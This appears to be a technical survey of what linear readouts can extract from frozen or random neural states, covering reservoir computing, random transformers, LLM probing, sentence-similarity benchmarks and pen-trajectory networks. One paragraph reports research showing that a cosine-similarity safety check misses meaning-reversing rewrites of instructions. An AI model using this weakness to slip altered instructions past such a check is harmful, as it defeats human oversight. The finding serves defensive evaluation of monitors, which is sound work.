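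Accuracy can understate the benefit of context. Suppose a language has two symbols, and each symbol repeats the previous one 90% of the time. A decoder that knows only the left neighbour of a blank is right 90% of the time, and so is a decoder that knows both neighbours. But the second decoder can be more confident when the neighbours agree than when they differ, which lowers the average uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.26 bits. This is one reason language-model studies usually report the loss, the average of −log p for the correct token, alongside or instead of accuracy.

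### Recall of random symbols

Kleyko and colleagues derive how accuracy in recalling random symbols should fall with delay. The readout gives each of D symbols a score, and it is right if the correct symbol beats the other D−1. Suppose the scores are Gaussian and independent with the same spread, and the correct symbol's average is s standard deviations above the others. The accuracy is then

∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)ᴰ⁻¹ dh

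where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point on it.

Suppose a network has N linear units with random input weights of ±1, and its recurrent weights rotate the state and shrink it by a factor γ at each step. With the training-free readout described earlier, the symbol from d steps ago adds γᵈN to its own score, and the other inputs together add noise with variance about N/(1−γ²). Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the noise gives s = γᵈ√(N(1−γ²)). The table applies this to 1,000 units, γ = 0.99 and ten symbols.

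| Steps back | s | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 85% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 55% |
| 200 | 0.6 | 22% |

Accuracy falls gradually towards the chance level of 10%. Kleyko and colleagues compared their theory with simulations of thirty kinds of echo state network, some with tanh units and some with fitted readouts, and its predictions held for all thirty.

Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut (2026), in *CogScale*, compared echo state networks with fully trained networks on 14 artificial tasks, limiting the number of trained weights. They trained only the linear readout of the echo state networks, although they also searched thousands of reservoir settings. On the harder version of a symbol-recall task, the error fell from 63% with 1,000 trained weights to zero with 10,000.

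Another task was to fill in masked items in a repeating pattern. The same increase in size cut the error on this task from 57% to 10%. The task lies between recall and inference because the masked item is missing from the input, but the network has usually received it in an earlier repeat. If the pattern length is fixed, a readout tuned to one delay can recover the item.

Echo state networks did much worse when they had to hold a whole sequence through a silent delay and then repeat it. Their best error was zero on the easy version and 70% on the hard one, where transformers stayed close to perfect. LSTMs also did poorly, with errors of 57% and 84% respectively. The echo state network's reservoir may still have held the sequence. Its readout uses the same weights at every step but must output a different symbol each time, so it has to combine the input sequence with the current position in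 the repetition. A weighted sum cannot combine them unless the reservoir has already done so.

### Language models with a random reservoir

In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) trained models with reservoirs of up to 65,536 units to predict the next token. They used the BabyLM dataset, which has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by the age of 13. They trained only the output layer, so all the models' knowledge of English is in the readout. This layer is a product of two matrices, which keeps the readout linear but limits it to 512 weighted sums of the state.

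The table also gives scores on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Trained weights | Loss per token | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state network, 1,024 units | 26 million | 5.02 | 56.2% |
| Echo state network, 32,768 units | 43 million | 4.63 | 60.0% |
| Echo state network, 65,536 units | 59 million | 4.69 | 60.5% |
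| GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch | 124 million | 4.80 | 58.7% |
| LSTM | 54 million | 4.12 | 67.8% |

Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the random reservoirs are clearly useful. Ueda and colleagues describe them as comparable or superior to the transformer. That is correct for this experiment, but every model went through the data only once, which puts transformers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on far more text, scores 82.2% on BLiMP. The LSTM is the more informative comparison. It had fewer trained weights than the largest reservoir but performed better, which suggests that learning what to keep helps considerably.

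Larger reservoirs did better, up to a point, but part of the improvement may come from identifying the latest token more reliably rather than from remembering more words. A state with 1,024 components cannot keep the codes of 50,257 tokens well apart. A bigram model, which predicts each token from counts of adjacent pairs, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

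*Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (Köster and Uchida, 2025) compared reservoirs with transformers at predicting the next character of Shakespeare from the previous 32. There were 59 possible characters, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.08. The best linear readout of a reservoir reached a loss of 2.01, and the best transformer reached 1.67. The largest model of each kind had about 155,000 trained weights.

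Another readout used a small nonlinear network to compute the decoding weights for each character from the reservoir's state. This improved the score from 2.01 to 1.73, even though the nonlinear readout's reservoirs had at most 160 units, compared with up to 2,600 for the linear readout. The smaller reservoirs can hardly have retained more text, so most of the improvement must come from the decoder. The linear score of 2.01 therefore understates how useful a reservoir's state can be.

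Reservoirs are still hard to scale because each state depends on the one before it. Pinna, Lagomarsini and colleagues (2026), in *ParalESN*, avoid this by using linear units that do not feed into one another, which lets a computer process all time steps in parallel. They prove that the design keeps the echo state property.

### Random layers inside transformers

Earlier experiments with random transformers had trained more than a readout. In *Reservoir Transformers*, Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) kept some of the middle layers of RoBERTa, a masked-word model similar to BERT, at their random initial weights and trained all the other layers from scratch. The resulting models filled in masked words about as well as fully trained ones. This is good evidence that a masked-word model does not need every layer trained, but weak evidence about what random layers retain, because the trained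 layers on either side can adapt to them.

In a 12-layer model, probes often did better on the frozen layers than on their trained neighbours. One task was to identify the main phrases that make up a sentence. The probe scored 48.4% on layer 8 (trained), 69.5% on layer 9 (random and frozen), and 29.2% on layer 10 (trained). Layer 9 computes its states from those of layer 8 alone, so it must have put existing information into a form or position that suited the probe better.

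In translation, the random layers that worked best had no attention. *Reservoir Transformers* concludes that a network should learn how to gather context, and that a random transformation of the result can then help.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, went further and froze every layer between the input and the output. They trained the token and position embeddings and the linear readout. They also trained each part alone, and the readout-only case matches a reservoir.

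| Task | Readout only | Input vectors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the value that followed a given marker | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Add modulo 199, on new pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |

In the marker task, the network receives up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and then one of the markers again, whose value it must recall. The linear readout alone mostly fails, presumably because random attention blends all the pairs. With trained input vectors, the same random layers pick out the right value every time. The readout-only score therefore measures what a linear decoder can extract from those particular states, but it greatly underestimates what the frozen layers can do with better inputs.

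Language was harder. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer with both parts trained reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one. With roughly 10 million trained weights, it did about as well as a small, fully trained transformer with 0.7 million. Its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

Another experiment by Zhong and Andreas may explain part of this gap. They tested how well both kinds of network could memorise arbitrary facts, each linking a pair of numbers to a third number. The fully trained transformer learned 80.5% of the facts, and the random one learned 4.5%. Knowing which words go together involves many such arbitrary combinations, and the input vectors and readout seem poorly suited to storing them. The reservoir language models of 2025 can store them only in the readout.

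### Later tokens from a single state

A trained network's frozen weights also contain knowledge of the language, which makes it harder to tell what the readout contributes. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether one state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already contains information about the token after next. They tried to predict GPT-J's own later output, using only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

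Linear readouts trained on 100,000 states were right about 25% of the time at layer 14 of 28, averaged over the paper's groups of tokens. This is only a little better than the 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which uses word-pair statistics. The comparison may put the readouts at a disadvantage, though, because the bigram counts came from 900,000 documents.

A different decoder did much better, at about 49% on the same layer. Pal and colleagues inserted the state into a fresh run of the frozen GPT-J, after a prompt of ten trained vectors, and let the model continue. They take this as evidence that the state encodes tokens further ahead, but I would attribute more of the result to the decoder.

 

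GPT-J also uses its own knowledge of English when decoding. It receives the next token as input before it predicts the one after, whereas the linear readouts receive only the original state. Once GPT-J has received "New", it can predict "York" with little information from the state.

### Earlier tokens that become unreadable

The following year, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), a group that included some of the same researchers, trained readouts to predict earlier tokens in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Language models often split a word into several tokens. Llama 2, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The researchers expected the state at a word's last token to contain information about the others. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained separate linear probes to predict the current token,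 the next one and each of the three before it.

Feucht and colleagues found that at the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy in predicting the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At most other positions, it declined much more gently. They call the sharp drop erasure, and suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word.

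Regularities in English are unlikely to explain the drop, because the probes at every layer were trained on the same text and could learn much the same things about common word pairs. Feucht and colleagues also considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training. That should also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens of names, but accuracy there did not drop.

"Erasure" is still a strong word for the result. The work on exact inversion implies that the last state almost certainly still differs between prompts, and the earlier positions keep their own states. A more cautious reading is that a linear probe trained on tokens of all kinds can no longer decode the tokens from the last state. Information about them might now lie in a different direction in that state, and a probe trained only on the last tokens of words could test this.

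Feucht and colleagues then used the drop between layers 1 and 9 to search Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found with Llama-2-7b, 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But the method recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. With Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names.

### When the readout lags behind the states

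Because a language model's output layer learns along with the states it reads, a change in a token's score can come from either, and *Learning to Read Out* separates the two. If h is the state and w is the token's row of readout weights, the score changes between two points in training by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

Suppose there is one component, and h rises from 2 to 3 while w rises from 1 to 4. The score rises from 2 to 12. Of this increase, 1 comes from the state alone, 6 from the readout alone and 3 from the two changing together, but this split can't be worked out from the score alone.

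In one of the paper's tests, the model must predict the verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb is "are", but a model that relied on the last noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe for whether the subject was singular or plural was nearly perfect by step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, while the model's own accuracy in choosing between the two verbs was still at chance.

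A probe that received only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance. No noun appeared in both the training and test prompts, so that probe could not rely on memorising which nouns are plural. The probe of the hidden states could identify plurals absent from its training data, so the information about which nouns are plural came from the network's weights and not from the probe.

The paper also applies the readout (the output layer) from one point in training to states from another. With Pythia-1B's states from step 256, the readout from step 1,000 gave a loss on Wikipedia text 1.50 nats lower than the readout from step 256. The states were identical, so the readout accounts for the whole difference. The result of a second swap is less secure. With states from step 1,000, the final readout raised accuracy on verbs from 80.0% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% after the researchers rotated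 the final readout to line up with the step-1,000 readout.

To test what caused the lag, the researchers trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned more slowly, there was a larger early gap between what a probe could decode and what the model's output expressed. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest case and by step 1,024 in the others. They ran each condition only once, in models of 31 million parameters, but the final losses agreed to within 0.06 nats. A model that gives wrong answers early in training may therefore have retained the context it needs in states that its readout cannot yet use.

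## Judging sentence similarity from frozen states

Judging whether two sentences have similar meanings requires less precise information than predicting a hidden token, because the readout doesn't have to identify one exact word. Knowing which words each sentence contains is often enough. Pretrained word vectors already place "dog" near "puppy" because the two words occur in similar contexts. A frozen network that receives such vectors can therefore score well on similarity without contributing anything, so its score means little unless it is compared with the score of the word vectors alone.

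### Cosine or a trained layer

The usual test is the STS Benchmark, which *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a selection of data from six years of competitions. It has 8,628 pairs of English sentences from news, image captions and forums, with human ratings from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" illustrate a rating of 5. A method's score is the correlation between its similarity values and the human ratings.

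The researcher must first reduce each sentence to one vector. This can be the last hidden state, the average of all the hidden states, or their maximum, taken separately for each component. The average and the maximum use the states from every position, so they may preserve information about words that the last state has lost.

The simplest way to compare the two vectors, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). Unlike a trained readout, this formula has no parameters fitted to the ratings. It tests whether the state as a whole is arranged by meaning, which is a stricter requirement than linear decodability. Suppose one component is always 10 and another, equal to 1 or −1, carries the meaning. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) then have a cosine of 0.98 even though they differ in meaning. A layer trained on the ratings would learn to ignore the first component.

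A trained layer, however, can't score similarity from u and v side by side, because any weighted sum of their components has the form f(u) + g(v). Take two unrelated sentences, p and q. Pairing each with itself should give two scores of 5, and pairing them with each other, in both orders, should give two scores of 0. But both totals equal f(p) + f(q) + g(p) + g(q), so they cannot be 10 and 0. The layer therefore needs features that compare the sentences. For entailment tasks, *SentEval*, a toolkit for testing sentence vectors (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), adds the absolute differences |u−v| and the products of matching components. The layer is linear in these features but not in the states.

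SentEval trains a model for the STS Benchmark but uses cosine similarity without training for the 2012 to 2016 competition data, so two similarity scores for the same encoder may measure different things.

### Two sentences with the same words

Suppose a recurrent network with three units halves its old state at each step and adds the new word's vector. If the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), its state after "dog bites man" is (0.25, 0.5, 1).

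| Sentence vector | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 |
| Last recurrent state | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.25) | 0.57 |
| Average of recurrent states | (0.58, 0.5, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.5, 0.58) | 0.91 |
| Maximum of recurrent states | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

No readout of the averaged word vectors can separate the two sentences, but a readout of the last recurrent state separates them easily. Taking the maximum also erases the difference.

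The last state can retain word order and still be a poor measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. If "cat" gets a fourth component of its own, "cat bites man" has a cosine of 0.95 with "dog bites man", while "dog bites cat" has a cosine of 0.24. Both differ from "dog bites man" by one word, but their cosines differ because the last word counts four times as much as the first.

If a benchmark has few reversed pairs, an encoder's score barely improves when it can tell the two sentences in such a pair apart. Suppose one pair in a hundred is a reversal that people rate at 1.8, and the other ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 5. A method that gives every reversal a 5 and matches the human ratings on all other pairs would still reach a correlation of about 0.98.

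The rating of 1.8 comes from a real pair. Cer and colleagues list "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" among the difficult examples from their 2017 competition. Five leading systems scored the pair between 3.2 and 5.0, yet their correlations on the English data were between 0.82 and 0.85. (These were not tests of frozen states. Two of the five systems, for example, combined hand-built features with trained networks, and another aligned word senses using a lexical database.)

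### Random encoders over trained word vectors

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much a sentence encoder adds to its word vectors. They used GloVe vectors, which have 300 components and come from a large collection of web text, and compared three random encoders:

- A random projection multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order.
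- A random LSTM reads the sentence in both directions, and the encoder pools its states.
- An echo state network also reads in both directions, with pooling over its states.

For each task, they used validation data to choose between average and maximum pooling. They trained only a logistic regression classifier on the resulting vectors and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

The trained encoders were InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs to recognise entailment. SkipThought is a recurrent network trained for about a month to generate the sentences before and after the one it reads. The ten tasks included similarity, sentiment, question type, entailment and paraphrase, and the table shows four of the ten. SICK-R is a second set of sentence pairs with human ratings.

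| Encoder | Dimensions | Question type | Entailment | SICK-R | STS Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 81.5% | 78.7% | 0.802 | 0.705 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 88.8% | 82.7% | 0.855 | 0.685 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 86.5% | 81.8% | 0.855 | 0.724 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 87.9% | 83.1% | 0.861 | 0.744 |
| InferSent, retrained | 4,096 | 90.8% | 84.1% | 0.885 | 0.773 |
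| SkipThought | 4,800 | 88.4% | 79.5% | 0.858 | 0.689 |

The word vectors alone reach 0.705 on the STS Benchmark with a trained layer. Cer and colleagues reported 0.406 for averaged GloVe vectors compared by cosine similarity. The two groups may have used different releases of GloVe, but much of the gap probably comes from training the layer.

Averaged over all ten tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points above the best random encoder, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points below that random encoder. Wieting and Kiela conclude that much of the power of sentence encoders appears to come from the word vectors, but not that random encoders are better. They note that SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. The random encoders also still depend on training, because they use GloVe word vectors, which capture word similarities learned from a great deal of text.

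On the STS Benchmark, the recurrent networks seem to add something. The echo state network beat the random projection of the same width by 0.059, twice InferSent's lead over the echo state network. Wieting and Kiela suspect that echo state networks did well mainly because they had more settings to tune. That can't be the whole explanation, because the random LSTM had fewer settings to tune and still beat the projection by 0.039, though it beat the original 300-component vectors by only 0.019. They also write that echo state networks beat the other random encoders on every task, but the projection did better on question type, and both the projection and the random LSTM did better on paraphrase.

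Extra width helps for reasons that have little to do with memory. Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's result that classes are easier to separate in more dimensions, but that result requires a nonlinear map. The average of randomly projected vectors is a projection of their average, so for a single sentence a linear readout can compute nothing from it that it couldn't compute from the original 300 numbers. The projection's gain on question type must come from maximum pooling, from an optional nonlinearity, or from the way the classifier trains on wider inputs. Widening the echo state network to 24,576 dimensions raised its score on nine of the ten tasks but lowered it on the STS Benchmark from 0.744 to 0.731, perhaps because of overfitting.

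Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing an encoder with a random projection of the same width or with an untrained, random version of itself. Both sides should use the same word vectors, classifier and classifier settings. They also warn about padding, the filler that makes sentences in a batch equally long. The published InferSent pooled over the padding in a non-standard way and scored 86.3% on product reviews. When they retrained it with the padding fixed, it scored 83.4%. That difference is larger than InferSent's average advantage over random encoders.

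### The same encoders on word order

Wieting and Kiela also tested the encoders on the ten probing tasks of Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues. One task is to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. Another is to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Encoder | STS Benchmark | Which word is present | Swapped neighbours |
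|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 0.705 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Random projection | 0.685 | 97.1% | 49.8% |
| Random LSTM | 0.724 | 94.1% | 55.2% |
| Echo state network | 0.744 | 92.4% | 62.9% |
| InferSent, retrained | 0.773 | 93.5% | 57.3% |
| SkipThought | 0.689 | 79.9% | 69.4% |

A similarity score is a poor indicator of whether a state retains word order. The pooled word vectors detect swapped words only at chance level but still reach 0.705 on similarity. SkipThought is best at detecting swaps and second worst at similarity, while InferSent is best at similarity but detects swaps less well than an untrained echo state network. The random encoders in the probing tasks had settings chosen for classification, so they may differ slightly from the ones used for the similarity scores.

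The swap test is itself indirect because the readout must also learn what normal English word order looks like, so 62.9% probably understates how much word order the echo state network retains.

### Similarity from frozen large language models

Researchers usually judge sentence similarity from frozen language models by the cosine between sentence vectors, with no trained layer. *ReverseEOL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting a sentence vector from LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives each method's average correlation over seven sets of sentence pairs.

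| Sentence vector | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Last token's state | 0.319 |
| Average of all states | 0.471 |
| Last token's state after a one-word prompt | 0.749 |
| The same, averaged with a vector from the reversed text | 0.787 |

The one-word prompt, called PromptEOL, puts the sentence in quotation marks and adds "means in one word:". This makes the likely next token a word that sums up the sentence, whereas the last state would otherwise mainly serve to predict whatever comes next, which may be only a full stop or the start of a new sentence. The model's weights are the same in every row, but the prompt changes the states it computes, so the rise from 0.319 to 0.749 does not measure an improvement in decoding the same state.

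Lin and colleagues run the model on the text in both its original and reversed word order, then average the two vectors. Adding the reversed text helps because the causal mask prevents the states of earlier words from including information about later ones. Averaging the vectors from two different forward prompts did not give the same benefit. One such pair scored 0.768, while the better of the two prompts scored 0.772 alone.

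They also found that reversed text on its own gave worse vectors than normal text, but much better ones than shuffled text. The model evidently uses word order to build the vector. But this does not establish that the vectors for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are far apart. Testing that would require sentence pairs like this one.

The choice of layer also affects the results. Lin and colleagues read the states of LLaMA-2-7B at layer 27 of 32. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites a comparison over 32 tasks in which intermediate layers often outperformed the last one.

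Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DySem*, use only part of each vector. They translate a sentence into several languages, run each version through the frozen model with the one-word prompt, and keep the components that are positive in every language. They then select up to 1,024 of these with the highest average values. To compare two sentences, they compute the cosine over only the components selected for either sentence.

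With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average correlation of 0.798 using about 995 components per pair. PromptEOL, using all 4,096, scored 0.727. Across ten models, 1,024 components chosen at random averaged 0.527, so the selected components are useful.

It is less clear how much of the improvement over PromptEOL comes from dropping components, because DySem also averages vectors from several translations and replaces the hidden state with the sum of all the attention layers' outputs. That sum beat the final hidden state in 61 of 70 comparisons, which fits an earlier claim in *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) that attention values represent sentence meaning better than hidden states do. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of components, scores levelled off at about 512 if the prompts were in each sentence's own language. With English prompts, scores kept rising until nearly 1,280, the largest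 number tried.

A selected subset of components can beat the whole state only because cosine similarity cannot ignore unhelpful components. The full state contains everything the subset does, and a trained layer could give the other components a weight of zero, though it might overfit. The result is therefore good evidence that cosine similarity underestimates these models, but it is not evidence that the discarded components carry no information. Some may encode the exact wording, which selection by translation tends to filter out.

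### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Negation most clearly shows that cosine similarity can follow wording instead of meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed safety check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original.

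Reversing a sentence's meaning often changes only one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Frias compared such reversals and paraphrases using nine configurations of text encoders on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 cases, every reversal had a higher cosine similarity to the original than every paraphrase did. He then matched the two groups for word overlap with the original. With the two strongest encoders, a paraphrase then scored higher than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The samples were small, with ten pairs in each group, but they suggest that these encoders' vectors retain information about the reversal and that differences in wording usually affect cosine similarity more.

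A good similarity score on an ordinary benchmark shows that the coarse content of a sentence survives pooling, but it can't show whether the exact wording does, because people rate paraphrases as very similar. They gave "There is a cook preparing food" and "A cook is making food" a 5, so a network that retained every word and one that retained only the gist could score equally well. Testing for word order or negation requires matched pairs like Frias's, or a probe trained directly on that property.

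## Writing pen trajectories from frozen states

A similarity test asks for one number per pair of sentences. In the pen task, the readout has to produce two numbers at every moment, the pen's horizontal and vertical position:

h(t) = a·x(t)

v(t) = c·x(t)

The weight vectors a and c have one weight for each unit and stay the same from the first stroke to the last, so the handwriting is a two-dimensional projection of the network's hidden-state trajectory. Constant terms make no difference to the argument. The readout has no timing information of its own, so if the pen turns at the right moment, something in the state must have changed at that moment.

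A network that writes a legible word looks impressive, but nearly all of the word may be in the readout's weights.

### Why one curve proves so little

Even the three-unit delay line can be used to draw letters. If its input is a single 1 followed by zeros, its states are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With a = (0, 1, 2) and c = (0, 2, 0), the pen visits the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which form the Greek letter Λ. If c is (2, 0, 2) instead, the pen draws a V. The network's input and states are the same for both letters, and the input doesn't resemble either one.

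The same thing happens in larger networks. Put the states of T moments side by side as the columns of a matrix X. To make the pen follow a chosen horizontal course h, a row of T numbers, we need weights for which aX = h. If the T columns are linearly independent, which requires at least T units, then

a = h(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

is an exact solution for any h, as multiplying both sides by X confirms. With 100 units and 50 time points, there are 50 conditions on 100 weights, so infinitely many readouts draw the curve perfectly. (This is the counterpart for curves of Cover's result on arbitrary labels.) The network could have received a spoken word, a burst of static or a single click, and some readout would still turn its states into a flawless signature.

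A readout always puts the pen in the same place for a given state, so a network whose state stops changing or repeats too early will fail. A perfect drawing of one curve therefore shows that the states kept changing in enough independent ways, but not what the network retained about its input.

### Curves selected by an earlier input

The test becomes informative when one fixed readout has to draw different curves after different inputs. For example, suppose a network has two separate delay lines of three units each. Input A sends a 1 into the first line, and input B sends a 1 into the second. The readout has a = (0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2) and c = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2).

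| Step | State after A | Pen | State after B | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 2) |

The pen now draws Λ after A and V after B. At step 3 the input is zero and the weights are the same in both cases, so the pen can be in different places only because the states still differ. The network has retained which input it received. That is one bit however elaborate the letters are, because their shapes are still in the readout. Choosing correctly among ten curves would need about 3.3 bits.

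The readout has to pass this test on new runs, because two runs of a noisy network differ even after the same input, and a readout with enough weights could learn to draw a different word for each. In *Organizational Regularities in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) focus on repeatability in their version of the task. They note that a linear readout can typically turn any varied, non-repeating sequence of states into any non-repeating curve, so they test whether the same input always produces the same sequence. Their test has two possible inputs, each followed by two points in the plane. A network fails if its spontaneous activity is unpredictable or if traces of earlier inputs disturb the new trajectory.

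*Evolutionary aspects of Reservoir Computing* (2018) describes two measures that capture both requirements. The rank of a matrix of states reached after different inputs should be high, so that a linear readout can separate those states. The rank of the matrix for noisy versions of the same input should be low.

Ridge regression can fit one readout to many trajectories because the products XXᵀ and YXᵀ add up over trajectories. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) uses this to process the states in batches and discard each batch after use. Training on more trajectories also constrains the weights more tightly. *Trajectory diversity and output matrix convergence in reservoir computing* (2026) reports that when reservoirs learn to predict chaotic systems, such as the Rössler and Lorenz-96 models, the fitted output matrices tend towards a common matrix as the number of training trajectories grows.

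That result may not carry over to handwriting. One set of weights can fit all trajectories of a chaotic system because they follow the same equations, whereas arbitrary words share no such rule. The weights might still converge as the number of words grows, but once the words require more independent states than the network has, the weights would converge to a compromise that draws many words badly.

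### Chaos and repeatability

Writing usually starts after the input has ended, which is a problem for an ordinary reservoir. Because its memory fades, its activity dies away without new input, leaving the readout with less and less signal from which to produce the pen trajectory.

Stronger recurrent weights solve this problem but cause another. In 2013, the neuroscientists Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano studied networks of 800 units that follow

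τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + input + noise

where τ, the time a unit takes to lose most of its activity when left alone, was 10 milliseconds. A factor g, the gain, sets the typical size of the random weights W. In large networks with g above 1, activity sustains itself and becomes chaotic. Laje and Buonomano used values from 1.5 to 1.8.

In a chaotic network, tiny differences between runs grow exponentially. Laje and Buonomano measured an average growth rate of 7.1 per second, which multiplies a difference by about 1,200 every second. At that rate, a difference of one part in a million becomes as large as the activity itself in less than two seconds. A readout can therefore fit one run perfectly and produce a scribble on the next.

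They also tested the untrained networks without noise and found that a readout could produce a pulse up to about 20 seconds after the input. They call this limit essentially useless, because the network cannot reproduce the trajectory under realistic conditions. As in the counting argument, the states are rich enough for a readout to fit almost any output on a single run, but the fit does not carry over to another run with noise.

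### Training a network to repeat itself

Laje and Buonomano solved this by training the recurrent weights before the readout. They gave the random network a 50-millisecond input and recorded the activity that followed, which they call the innate trajectory. They then trained the network to reproduce this trajectory from other starting states and despite noise. Each trained unit works like a readout of the units that feed into it, with its own recorded activity as the target. In most simulations they adjusted the incoming weights of 60% of the units, and 20 to 30 training runs were enough.

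| Stage | Recurrent weights | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| Record the innate trajectory | Random and fixed | Not used |
| Make the trajectory repeatable | Trained | Not used |
| Learn the drawings | Frozen | Trained |
| Test | Frozen | Frozen |

In the handwriting experiment, the network had to write "chaos" after one brief input and "neuron" after another. Two linear outputs controlled the pen. After training, the network wrote the right word from different starting states and with continuous noise in every unit. Each word took a little over a second, more than a hundred times τ, and the input ended before the writing had properly begun, so the recurrent connections must have preserved the difference between the two inputs.

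They then disturbed the network 300 milliseconds into a run with a 10-millisecond pulse to all the units. The pen left its path, but over a few hundred milliseconds the network returned to its trajectory and the writing became clear again. The pulse contained no information about which word to write or how far the pen had got, so the disturbed state must have kept both. Even a perfect drawing on an undisturbed run would not have shown that the memory is robust.

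The stability was also limited to the trained input and the training window. After training, the growth rate of small differences was about zero for the trained input within that window, but still 3.1 per second for an untrained input, and 2.8 per second for the trained input once the window had passed. Shuffling the trained weights among the existing connections destroyed the stability, so it depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes.

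Laje and Buonomano also tested how long the network could delay a pulse. An 800-unit network learned a delay of five seconds but not six. On average, the longest delay learned with their method was about five times that of two alternatives. One fed the output back into a random network with fixed recurrent weights, and the other trained as many recurrent weights but used only the output error. Vitay (2016) published an independent reimplementation of the model, *[Re] Robust timing and motor patterns by taming chaos*.

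Because the recurrent weights were never trained on the words, the separate roles of the readout and the frozen network are unusually clear. The readout stores the letters, and the network tracks which word to write and how much of it has been written.

### Hearing a digit and writing it

Goudar and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, gave a network a harder task than telling two brief pulses apart. The network received a spoken digit as 12 frequency channels and then wrote the digit. The writing began 300 milliseconds after the word ended, and the network received only noise as input while it wrote. A third linear output controlled whether the pen touched the page.

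The recordings came from five women who each said every digit from zero to nine ten times. For the test across speakers, the network had 4,000 units and trained on 90 recordings from three of the women. The test set was the other 410 recordings, including 200 from the two women who were not in the training data. An image classifier, fine-tuned on the digit shapes the pen was supposed to draw, labeled each drawing with a digit.

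| Training of the recurrent weights | Digits written correctly |
|---|---|
| None (reservoir) | 20% |
| For the writing period only | 71% |
| For listening and writing | 98.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. Goudar and Buonomano trained the readout afterwards, the same way in every case, and kept all weights fixed during the tests.

It would be wrong to conclude from the 20% that the reservoir had failed to register the digit. The external sound partly suppresses the chaos while the network listens, and Goudar and Buonomano blame the poor score largely on the writing period, when the chaos returns. The middle row supports them. That network had no targets to match while it listened, yet it wrote 71% of the digits correctly, so its state at the end of a word must often have identified the digit. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the same recurrent weights operate in both periods,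 and training them for writing also changes how the network listens.)

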